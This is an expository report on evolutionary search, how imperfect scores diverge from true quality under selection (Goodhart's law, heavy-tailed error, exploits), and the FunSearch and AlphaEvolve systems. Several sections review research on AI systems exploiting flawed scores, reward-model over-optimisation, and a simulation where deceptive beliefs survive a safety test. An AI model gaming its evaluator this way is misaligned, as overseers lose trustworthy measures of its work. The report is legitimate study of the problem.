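# Evolutionary search and the problem of scoring quality

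## How search by generating and selecting works

In evolutionary search, a computer produces many possible solutions to a problem, scores each one, keeps the best and builds new ones from them. It is one kind of generate-and-select search, which includes any method that makes many candidates and keeps the high scorers. A candidate is one proposed solution, such as a program, a circuit, an image, a text, an animal or a research idea. Engineers were using early versions of evolutionary search by the 1960s, modeled on natural selection and animal breeding. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) mentions later successes, including antennas that NASA flew in space and patentable electronic circuits.

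The method also finds new mathematics. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's evolutionary system of the same name found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm for this case in 56 years. But to search for a good essay with the same loop, somebody first has to decide how to score essays. The score could come from a word count, a panel of readers or a language model with a marking guide, and the search will then produce essays that do well on that measure.

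Novikov and colleagues divide the work in the same way, with the human defining the "What?" and the system finding the "How?". They call the automatic score a key advantage, but also a limitation because it rules out tasks that need manual experiments. Even in mathematics, defining the "What?" can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide the system to valid solutions.

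### The loop

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) says that evolution happens wherever replication, variation and selection occur together. A computer can supply all three, with replication done by copying a data structure. The search begins with either a population of random candidates or one crude solution written by hand. Variation then makes new candidates from old ones. Mutation changes a copy at random, recombination (or crossover) joins parts of two parents, and in recent systems a language model rewrites a parent program.

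An evaluator then scores each candidate, using a rule that researchers in evolutionary computing call the fitness function. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's evaluator as deterministic code, usually supplied by the user, that runs a candidate program and gives it a numerical score. Selection favours high-scoring candidates as parents of the next round. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out or someone is satisfied with the result.

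In this example, each candidate is a string of ten bits, and its score is the number of ones. The search below starts from four random strings. In each generation, it keeps the two highest-scoring strings as parents, makes two children by joining the front of one parent to the back of the other, and flips one random bit in each child.

| Generation | Four candidates, with scores | Best | Average |
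|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1011001011 (6), 1100110100 (5), 0110010100 (4), 0001000110 (3) | 6 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1110101011 (7), 1011001011 (6), 1100110100 (5), 0011010100 (4) | 7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1111011011 (8), 1110101011 (7), 1011001011 (6), 1010101001 (5) | 8 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 1111111011 (9), 1111011011 (8), 1110101011 (7), 1111001010 (6) | 9 | 7.5 |

The string that scored 7 in generation 1 combined the first half of 1100110100 with the second half of 1011001011 to make 1100101011, and then had a lucky flip of the third bit. Its sibling had an unlucky flip, scored 4 and left no descendants. This run was lucky, and scores in an ordinary run would also rise, but more slowly.

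The steps that made new strings, flipping and joining, used no information about ones and would work the same way for any goal. Only the counting rule connects the search to its goal. The search also did not need to calculate a gradient, which shows which small change to a candidate would raise its score fastest and is central to training neural networks. Mouret and Clune describe this as "black box" optimisation, meaning that the search can find out how well a candidate performs without access to the function that produces the score. The selection rule above uses only the ranking of the scores, not their size, so the same strings would survive if every count were cubed. A person who can pick the better of two candidates could therefore replace the counting rule.

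Suppose the goal is now "a beautiful string". Mutation, recombination and selection can stay the same, but there is no rule to put in the scoring step. One could try scoring symmetry, with a point for each of the five mirrored pairs of bits that match. The search would soon reach the full score of 5, which 32 of the 1,024 possible strings achieve, including 0000000000. But the symmetry score doesn't measure whether any of the 32 is beautiful, and the search has no other information.

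### Partial credit

A ranking is useful only if it separates the candidates the search produces. Suppose the evaluator gave 1 to the string of ten ones and 0 to everything else. Although this rule defines the goal exactly, all four starting strings would score 0, so selection would have to pick parents at random. The search would then be no better than guessing, which takes 1,024 tries on average. Under the counting rule, a search that flips one random bit at a time and keeps the flip whenever the count rises needs about 22 tries from a random start. With 100 bits, guessing takes roughly 10³⁰ tries and the bit-flipping search takes about 450.

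This is why a problem can have a perfect evaluator and still suit evolutionary search badly. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the paper on AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues call for a "rich" score that measures improvement, not a binary signal. They exclude theorem proving from their method's scope because it was unclear how to score an incomplete proof. They contrast it with a standard logic problem, satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible, where the number of clauses satisfied is a natural score. A rich score matters less as the source of candidates improves. If a model produces a correct proof once in fifty attempts, a yes-or-no checker is enough.

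Partial credit also carries a risk, because it usually means rewarding something other than the goal. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for people setting up AlphaEvolve, uses a tournament as its example. If the score is matches won, many candidates tie and the search stalls, so the guide recommends adding partial credit for points scored within matches. The score becomes wins + w × (points scored / points possible), with w below 1. A larger w can rank players in the wrong order. For example, a player with 4 wins and 20% of the possible points should rank above one with 3 wins and 90%. At w = 0.5, their scores are 4.1 and 3.45, which preserves that order. At w = 2, their scores are 4.4 and 4.8, and the search starts to favor players that score many points but lose matches.

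### One round or many

The simplest generate-and-select method, best-of-n, draws n candidates independently in a single round and keeps the one with the highest score. On the 100-bit problem, the best of 1,000 random strings has about 66 ones, while the one-flip search reaches all 100 in about 450 tries. The one-flip search does better because each small gain becomes the starting point for the next. This works because a slightly better string is always one flip away, which isn't true of many real problems.

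A search for quantum error-correcting codes shows the same weakness in random sampling. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compares several methods by the total number of logical qubits (the protected units of information) in the best codes each method found across eight lattice sizes. Taking ten times as many random samples raised the total by a factor of only 1.7, to 299. A genetic algorithm, the classical form of evolutionary search, reached 1,037. Some of that gap may be due to the two methods representing the codes differently.

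When a language model writes the candidates, however, they are informed guesses, and best-of-n becomes a serious alternative to evolutionary search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared three methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per method per problem. Plain best-of-n matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four of the nine. A second baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. It ran for several rounds and showed the model a few earlier programs, chosen at random from those that had run without error, regardless of score. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because of the expense, so narrow wins and losses mean little, but these results give little sign of a large benefit from choosing parents by score.

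How people set up the problem made a large difference. On one of the nine problems, an inequality where a smaller bound is better, all the methods improved the published value of 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem and the code that checked solutions so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) also finds, from records of individual runs, that only a few steps separate the starting program from the winner, so most of a run's budget goes to branches that contribute nothing to the winning program. On mathematical benchmarks, tuning the numerical settings of a single program from the middle of a run often did as well as continuing the run. Searching over many rounds is a sound idea, but its advantage over simpler sampling depends on the problem and on who or what writes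 the candidates.

Keeping only the top scorers also makes the survivors soon resemble one another, and the search settles on a local optimum, a candidate that scores better than similar ones but worse than some very different one. Quality-diversity search instead keeps the best candidate of each kind. Its standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune explain with robots. The user chooses a performance measure, such as speed, and a few features, such as height and weight, and divides the features into a grid. Each cell holds the fastest robot found so far at that height and weight. The program picks a filled cell at random, varies its robot, measures the offspring, and places it in the cell for its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. A slow, heavy design therefore survives until a faster one of the same build appears, and its descendants may be the fastest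 in some other cell. In Mouret and Clune's preliminary experiments, MAP-Elites often produced a better overall winner as well. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source coding agent, reports that the agent surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only with MAP-Elites, and not by simply keeping the highest scorers. AlphaEvolve also uses MAP-Elites, according to Mouret's web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms*. The method still requires a score, and the user must also choose the features.

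### Proxies, exploits and Goodhart's law

The target is the quality that the people running a search want, and a proxy is a measurable stand-in for it. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a legged robot that should walk with a stable gait, for which an intuitive fitness function is the distance it covers before it falls. Stability is the target and distance is the proxy. The two agree for most robots that anyone would think of building, but a search also tries more unusual designs, for which they may not agree.

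An exploit is a candidate that scores high because of a flaw in the evaluator rather than because it has the target quality. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such solutions as meeting the letter of a task but violating its spirit. One of its examples is a household robot scored on how little clutter is visible, which could earn full marks by pushing things under tables. The score would still be a correct measure of visible clutter.

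Some proxies fail less visibly. In the search for quantum codes, the language-model runs used a score that included an estimate of each code's distance, a measure of how many errors the code can withstand. When the researchers ran an exact solver on the results, they found that the estimates were too high. The solver was an independent check, meaning that it measured the target but the search never used its measurements for selection. Without such a check, researchers can't tell an inflated score from a real improvement.

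The general observation is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about the audit of British universities, she wrote that a measure that people have turned into a target "ceases to be a good measure". She was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar sentence the year before. Strathern's "target" is the number that people aim for, which this report calls the proxy.

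Goodhart and Strathern were writing about people and institutions, which can notice a measure and change what they do. The same problem arises in a search even if the candidates are unaware of the measure. Among thousands of random variants, a few will score well for the wrong reason, and selection keeps them for their scores. The damage depends on how closely the proxy follows the target and on the selection pressure, which is how strongly the search favours high scores. Keeping 1 candidate in 1,000 applies far more pressure than keeping 1 in 2.

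### Four situations

How much of this matters in practice depends on what anyone can find out about the target, and it helps to separate four situations.

In the first, a program can compute the target. FunSearch worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest possible set of points in a certain grid with no three on a line. The evaluator checks that no three points in the set are on a line and returns the size of the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe such problems as "easy to evaluate" though "hard to solve". The proxy and the target are the same here, so the remaining dangers are bugs in the checking code and requirements that nobody wrote into it.

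In the second case, someone can measure the target, but each measurement takes time or money. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, because AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. To reduce the computing needed, they offer a cascade of tests that starts with the least demanding, and only candidates that pass go on to the more demanding ones. The early tests therefore serve as a proxy for the later ones, and a candidate that would have scored well on the last test can be eliminated by the first.

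In the third situation, as with essays, people can judge the target but cannot define it. A reader can often tell which of two essays is better without being able to state a rule that a program could apply. The reader can serve as the evaluator, but slowly. Judging a million candidates at ten seconds each would take one person about 116 days without sleep. A search of that size needs a faster evaluator that predicts the reader's judgments, and those predictions are a proxy for the judgments themselves.

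In the fourth, nobody can reliably judge the target. For example, experts disagree today about the long-run importance of a research idea, and the evidence may arrive decades later. It is still easy to build an evaluator that scores every idea, and the loop will run on those scores as smoothly as it ran on the count of ones. The scores will rise over the generations, but there is no independent check on whether the ideas are improving.

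## What selecting on an imperfect score does to the true quality

Suppose each candidate has a true quality V, and the evaluator gives it a score U = V + E, where E is the error. If an essay deserves a 6 and a reader gives it a 7, then V is 6, E is 1 and U is 7. The search can select only on U. Whether stronger selection on U also raises V depends mostly on the largest errors and which candidates have them.

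### Ordinary noise

Suppose the quality V and the error E are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the search draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score U = V + E, the winner's score will average about 3.55. Since V and E have the same distribution, each contributes half of that on average, so the winner's average quality is about 1.77. Selecting on V itself would give an average quality of about 2.51. The noise therefore reduces the gain in quality by about 30%, and selecting on 100 noisy scores gives about the same average quality as selecting on 16 exact ones.

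When scores are noisier, the winner tends to have a higher score but lower true quality. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the best of 100 scores about 7.9, of which only about 0.8, a tenth, is quality. In general, the share of the winner's score that is quality equals the variance of the true quality V divided by the variance of the score U. Animal breeders use the same kind of fraction to predict how much a flock will improve.

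Noise of this kind makes selection less effective, but selecting from more candidates still raises the expected quality. With both standard deviations back at 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected quality of 2.29, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 has 2.72.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about AI agents, treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to deal with, because Bayes' rule supplies a correction. For the winner above, the correction is to halve the score of 3.55. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the search picks the same candidate but predicts its quality more accurately. The correction can change the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a candidate with a score of 3 and an error standard deviation of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5, so it is a better choice than a candidate with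 a score of 4 and an error standard deviation of 3, whose expected quality is only 0.4.

### Heavy-tailed error

A normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws. Extreme errors are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution. For example, if the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for any x from 1 upwards, an error exceeds 5 once in 125 draws and exceeds 10 once in 1,000.

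A candidate could score above 10 under this rule with a quality near 0 and an error of about 10, which happens roughly once in 1,000 draws. It could also do so with a quality of 5 and an error of 5, but a quality above 5 alone occurs only once in 3.5 million draws. Nearly every candidate with such a score therefore has ordinary quality and a huge error. The table gives the average quality of the survivors as the search becomes more selective, with V standard normal in both columns.

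| Share of candidates kept | Average quality, normal error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| About 1 in 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| About 1 in 90 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| About 1 in 940 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The heavy-tailed score does slightly better under weak selection, because most of its errors lie close together. Anyone who tested both scores by keeping the top third would prefer it. Once fewer than about 1 in 10 are kept, however, stronger selection makes the survivors worse, and their average quality falls back towards 0, the average for a random draw.

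Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, in general, the expected quality of candidates scoring at least t returns to the plain average of V as t rises if four conditions hold. V and E must be independent, and V must have a finite mean. The error E must be subexponential, which is slightly stricter than being heavy-tailed: when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large. Finally, the tail of V must be sufficiently lighter than the tail of E, meaning that for some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(E > t) goes to zero as t grows.

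They also prove that selecting harder instead raises expected quality without bound if quality has no upper limit, the error is independent of quality, and the error's tail falls off fast enough, as a normal tail does.

This second result depends heavily on the errors being independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the score is exact, except for candidates with a quality between −1 and 1, whose scores have normal errors with a variance of 4. Every error is light-tailed, and the errors average zero at each level of quality. But the highest scores go almost entirely to middling candidates, because only they can score above their true quality. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0, although a direct calculation gives 1. With either value, quality does not keep rising as selection gets stronger.

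El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. The theorem for independent heavy-tailed error is an example of the weak form, because in the limit the search does no better or worse than a random draw.

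Kwa and colleagues were concerned with training a language model to produce text that a reward model scores highly. A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, measured by KL divergence, hoping to stay where the scores are reliable. This penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A model that behaves normally 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise produces a text with a mistaken reward of 10,000 adds 10 to its average reward but barely changes its behaviour. They prove that the average reward can rise without limit in this way while the divergence shrinks to zero.

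To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, they scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts with two open models. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. This is only mildly reassuring, because sampling is a poor way to find extreme values and a further search for high-scoring texts covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. They also think that error and quality are probably not independent in practice, which could explain why other researchers found that quality rises and then falls as selection on a reward model gets stronger.

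### Rare exploits

An exploit is an extreme case of heavy-tailed error. Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator and gets the top score. The chance that n candidates include at least one such candidate is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000.

If exploits have an average quality of 0 and all other candidates follow the normal model, the winner's expected quality is about 1.6 with 100 candidates, 0.8 with 1,000 and 0.02 with 5,000. The evaluator is the same in each case, and the larger searches do worse only because they are more likely to find its flaw. A trial run would probably not have revealed the flaw, because a researcher who checked the score on 100 random candidates would have a 90% chance of seeing no exploit.

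Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a small flaw in a score can lead to the worst outcome. In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn, because then they crash. A system that agrees with the first three ratings but gives the crash 1.0 will choose the crash once it optimises strongly enough. They prove that when people rate no outcome as perfect, misrating a single one can be enough for the worst result. If the outcomes form a continuous range, then for any accuracy test that tolerates some error, some scoring function passes the test but has its maximum in a very thin spike at the worst outcome.

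These proofs show that such scoring functions exist. Cross and colleagues say that their results do not show how likely training is to produce one, and that the function they construct is not natural. Evolutionary search still gives some reason to worry, because it tries so many unusual candidates that it may find even a narrow spike.

One proposed remedy is to limit selection pressure. A quantilizer does this by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of candidates instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Under the assumptions above, the top 1% of candidates contains all the exploits, which make up a tenth of that group. A random pick from it has a 10% chance of being an exploit whether the search draws 5,000 candidates or 5 million, and its expected quality stays near 1.7. The user has to choose the fraction carefully, because a pick from the top 0.1% would nearly always be an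 exploit.

In best-of-n, a person who spots an exploit can discard it and take the runner-up, but in a search with many rounds, the exploit becomes a parent of later candidates. Suppose a population of 100 reproduces by keeping its better half and making two copies of each survivor. A single exploit that passes intact to its copies would double every generation and fill the whole population by the seventh. The search also has more chances to find an exploit, because 50 generations of 100 new candidates give it 5,000 draws. Mutation can then improve the exploit like any other trait.

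### Four mechanisms

Noise and exploits are not the only ways in which a score can come apart from its target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: selecting on the proxy also selects for noise, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone.
- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure and the readings no longer match the damage.
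- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything.
- Adversarial: other people pursue their own goals through the proxy, as in the story of colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

The model U = V + E with independent noise is Manheim and Garrabrant's simple case of the regressional kind, which they consider unavoidable for any inexact measure. The regressional and extremal kinds need only selection, so they can arise when the candidates are just strings of bits. *Embedded Agency* treats the extremal kind as more worrying than the regressional kind because the change can be sharp and come with little warning. A correction estimated from ordinary candidates can fail for extreme ones, where the error follows a different rule. The adversarial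 kind requires an agent with its own goals, so it becomes relevant to a search when people or capable AI models write the candidates and know how the evaluator works.

The categories overlap. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is somewhat persuasive, because Goodhart described a relationship that collapses under pressure, whereas with normally distributed noise the relationship holds and the winner is merely less good than it looks.

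### Leaving out something people value

A score can also fail without any noise, because it measures only some of what people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. It describes the world as a list of features, and people want more of each, other things being equal. Resources are limited, so at some point one feature can rise only if another falls, and each feature has a minimum. An AI system receives a proxy that depends on only some of the features and keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

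Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose that the four features start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and that none can fall below 0. The squares add up to only 80 at first, so revenue and engagement can both rise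 to about 3.7 without lowering the other two, which brings the total to 19.5. Further gains require lowering diversity and well-being. The total can still reach 20, with all four features at 5, but the proxy continues to rise after that point. It is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0, and the total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. In the paper's own calculations, utility eventually falls below its starting level for every pair of features that the designers might put in the proxy.

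An omitted feature at its minimum is not always disastrous, so the authors prove a second theorem about when it is. Its central condition is compactness, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any chosen level of utility. If this condition holds and an omitted feature can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level.

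Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best possible state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to x of about 4.25 and y of 0. This lowers utility from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for someone who started at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why one ends in harm and the other in benefit. The theorem guarantees harm only if the minimum of an omitted feature is low enough, and here the minimum of 0 limits the loss.

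Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If we map x + y into the range from 0 to 1 and keep all states in the same order, compactness fails. But the search still ends in the same corner, which is still worse than the starting point (3, 3).

Neth offers two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state with the highest possible utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then misses the best outcome, although it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then eventually does harm. The start at (3, 3) meets Actual Balance, but the start at (2, 2) does not.

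Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it means that losing the omitted feature would be worse than what people have now. But people who run a search can check it by asking, for each quality missing from the score, whether the best imaginable result without that quality would still beat their starting point. An essay scored on grammar and vocabulary but not truth probably wouldn't.

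A score that covers all the right features can still fail if it weighs them wrongly, a possibility that Neth notes and Cross and colleagues analyse. Their example is a restaurant run by an AI system whose score counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the weights are wrong, the highest-scoring plan can be to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction altogether. Optimising such a proxy at least never wastes resources, because it ends at a point where improving one feature would mean giving up some of another.

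The proposed remedies depend on information that people often lack. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility rises if the system leaves omitted features untouched. It also rises if people keep revising the proxy to cover what matters most at the time, provided that the system works efficiently and changes the world slowly between revisions. Neth replies that both remedies require measuring the features that people left out because they were hard to measure. He suggests, more modestly, stopping as soon as true utility begins to fall and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that may be hard to see, particularly when the damage appears late. All of these theorems concern the long run, and none specifies how many rounds of search are safe.

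### A simulation of selected beliefs

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies selection on an imperfect test in a simulated evolving population. Each member is a simplified AI model that holds a set of "beliefs". Each belief has one number for how well it does on a safety test and another, its true value, for how much good it does in reality. Models that score better on the test leave more descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the test score but has a negative true value. The simulation involves no actual AI systems, and it assumes that beliefs act independently and that their effects add up.

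The simplest version has no mutation, and Eicher ran it 50 times at each setting. When test results and true value had no correlation, the final population had an average true value of −0.03, and 35% of its beliefs were deceptive. With a perfect correlation, the average true value was 0.40 and no deceptive beliefs remained. The average test score ended between 0.39 and 0.43 across the whole range of correlations, so someone who saw only the scores could hardly have known how well the test tracked true value.

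A correlation of 0.8 with quality is higher than the 0.71 of the noisy score at the beginning of this section. By Eicher's formula, about 10% of beliefs are still deceptive at 0.8 before selection. Eicher reports that even at this level, the deceptive beliefs that became fixed (spread through the whole population) varied between runs. A good test therefore lowers the average amount of deception but does not guarantee the result of any single run. Without mutation, the population can only reshuffle what it started with, so chance plays a large part in which beliefs survive.

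In a second version, the beliefs came from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. The deceptive beliefs did as well on the test as the benign ones. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, about 32% of the final ones were deceptive. These figures are not quite comparable, because the 32% also includes beliefs from the other clusters that happened to have a good test result and a negative value, and some of those were present from the start. Adding mutation let selection raise test scores much further. Under the strongest selection, the average score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but the true value stayed slightly below zero and was lower than under weak selection.

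Eicher then tried several remedies. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Gradually improving the correlation between the test and true value reduced both deception and test scores, and its benefit to true value was statistically borderline. When Eicher combined both remedies with mutation, true value rose by 0.12 and the share of deceptive beliefs fell by about 9 percentage points, with no significant change in test scores. He did not test the remedies in pairs, so improving the correlation and adding mutation might have worked as well without the rewriting.

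## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: targets that a program can score

Google DeepMind built FunSearch, and later AlphaEvolve, for problems whose target a program can compute exactly, so a vague target can't be the reason a search fails. In both systems, a language model rewrites programs, a fixed evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the high-scoring versions become the parents of later ones.

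### A set that anyone can check

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three on a line. Each point is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Three points are on a line if, at every position, their numbers are all the same or all different. Scientific American traces problems of this kind to the card game Set, which is the four-dimensional version. Each card has a number, colour, shape and shading, with three options for each, and players look for three cards that form a line.

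When n is 2, the grid has nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. To check this, take each of the six pairs, find the one point that would complete a line, and see whether the set contains it. For example, (0,2) completes the line through (0,0) and (0,1). All six completing points contain a 2, so none is in the set, and the set scores 4. The same procedure works when n is 8 and the grid has 6,561 points. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check in about a second.

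This check doesn't require knowing the best possible answer. *Caps and progression-free sets in ℤmn* (2020) lists exact maximum sizes only up to six dimensions: 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112. A search in eight dimensions can't measure how far it is from the largest possible set, but selection only requires comparing the sizes of valid sets, which can be done exactly.

### How FunSearch found a larger one

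FunSearch used an outer program, written by the researchers, that goes through the grid in order of priority and adds each point unless it would complete a line with two points already chosen. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. Every function that runs properly therefore produces a valid cap set, and the evaluator only has to count its points.

One simple priority function puts points without a 2 first. The outer program then adds all 2ⁿ points made of 0s and 1s, since no three of them are on a line, and can add no others. This gives 4 points in two dimensions, which is the maximum, but only 256 in eight. FunSearch improved on such functions by showing the model some of the better ones found so far, asking for a new one, running it and storing it with its score. In 2023, it found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously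 known had 496.

Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that this success surprised him. The language models were simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem, so he credits the repeated small improvements to the code. The researchers also learned from the results of a related search, for building blocks of cap sets in very high dimensions. They noticed that some high-scoring functions treated positions four apart in the same way, so they restricted the search to sets with that symmetry. They soon achieved the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on cap set sizes.

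### From one function to whole programs

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop with fewer restrictions. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, which had to be scored within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and its evaluations can run for hours on many machines. AlphaEvolve also benefits from stronger language models, whereas FunSearch did not.

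An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem, a crude starting program and an evaluation function that the system cannot rewrite. The language model receives some of the better programs so far, along with feedback and any advice from the user, and proposes changes to the code.

For most of the mathematical work, the candidates were themselves search programs. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and was scored on the quality of the best construction it produced. Calling a language model takes a lot of compute, but a single call can produce a program that tries millions of constructions using little compute. The winning result may come from a chain of such programs, in which early ones search widely and later ones make fine adjustments. The chain can be hard to understand, but anyone can check the final construction.

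In a second arrangement, the "generalizer mode", the system searches for one program that works for every problem size n. The evaluator runs each program on many values of n and averages the scores, in the hope that a program that does well on all of them has captured a general pattern.

### Sixty-seven problems

Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind and the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems and matched it for 36, which leaves 8 where it fell short. The four researchers set out to report everything they tried, including brief attempts, so these counts are more informative than a list of successes.

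One of the improvements concerns a constant from the design of ring-shaped communication networks. Earlier work had shown that the constant is at least 1.1, and AlphaEvolve found 15 pairs of numbers that raise this lower bound to 1.119. The mathematicians say a clever program written by a person would have found such numbers eventually, but with AlphaEvolve they spent hours on the problem instead of weeks. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert working for a few months might have obtained any one of the results. With AlphaEvolve, four people could get comparable results in a day or two, in many fields where they were not experts.

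A high score was sometimes only a proxy for the result that mathematicians wanted. In one problem about sets of points that contain a line in every direction, the evaluator tested each construction on many large primes, but the mathematicians wanted a construction that worked for infinitely many. They asked Deep Think, another Google system, to prove a formula for the size of the sets. In three dimensions, a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. The mathematicians had to check the proofs for four and five dimensions by hand.

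### A score that covered only perfect squares

The clearest difference between what people asked for and what they scored came from a problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place as few non-overlapping rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. An easy construction uses 2n − 2 tiles. When n is a perfect square, the true minimum is n + 2√n − 3, so the contest's 2025 × 2025 grid needs 2,112 tiles instead of 4,048.

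The mathematicians used the generalizer mode and told AlphaEvolve in the prompt to find a construction for all n, but the evaluator tested programs only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling for every perfect square. When the mathematicians ran one such program on all the other sizes, its tilings were optimal for some and suboptimal for others, with no consistent pattern. The best construction for perfect squares differs slightly from the one that works for all n, and the score did not favour the general one.

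Each score correctly counted the tiles and added a penalty for breaking the rules, so there was no bug and the program did not cheat. The prompt could influence which programs the model wrote, but the evaluator's scores alone determined which ones survived. The mathematicians knew about the restriction and found the gap with a simple independent check on sizes that the search had never used. Testing only more perfect squares would have revealed no failures.

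### What made a good evaluator

In their conclusions, the four mathematicians describe the choice of evaluator as critical. Some evaluators drew the search towards trivial solutions, so the mathematicians had to design scores that avoided them. Smooth scores sometimes worked better than counts. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders led to faster and more successful searches than a count of those touching, because the score improved as cylinders moved closer, even before they made contact.

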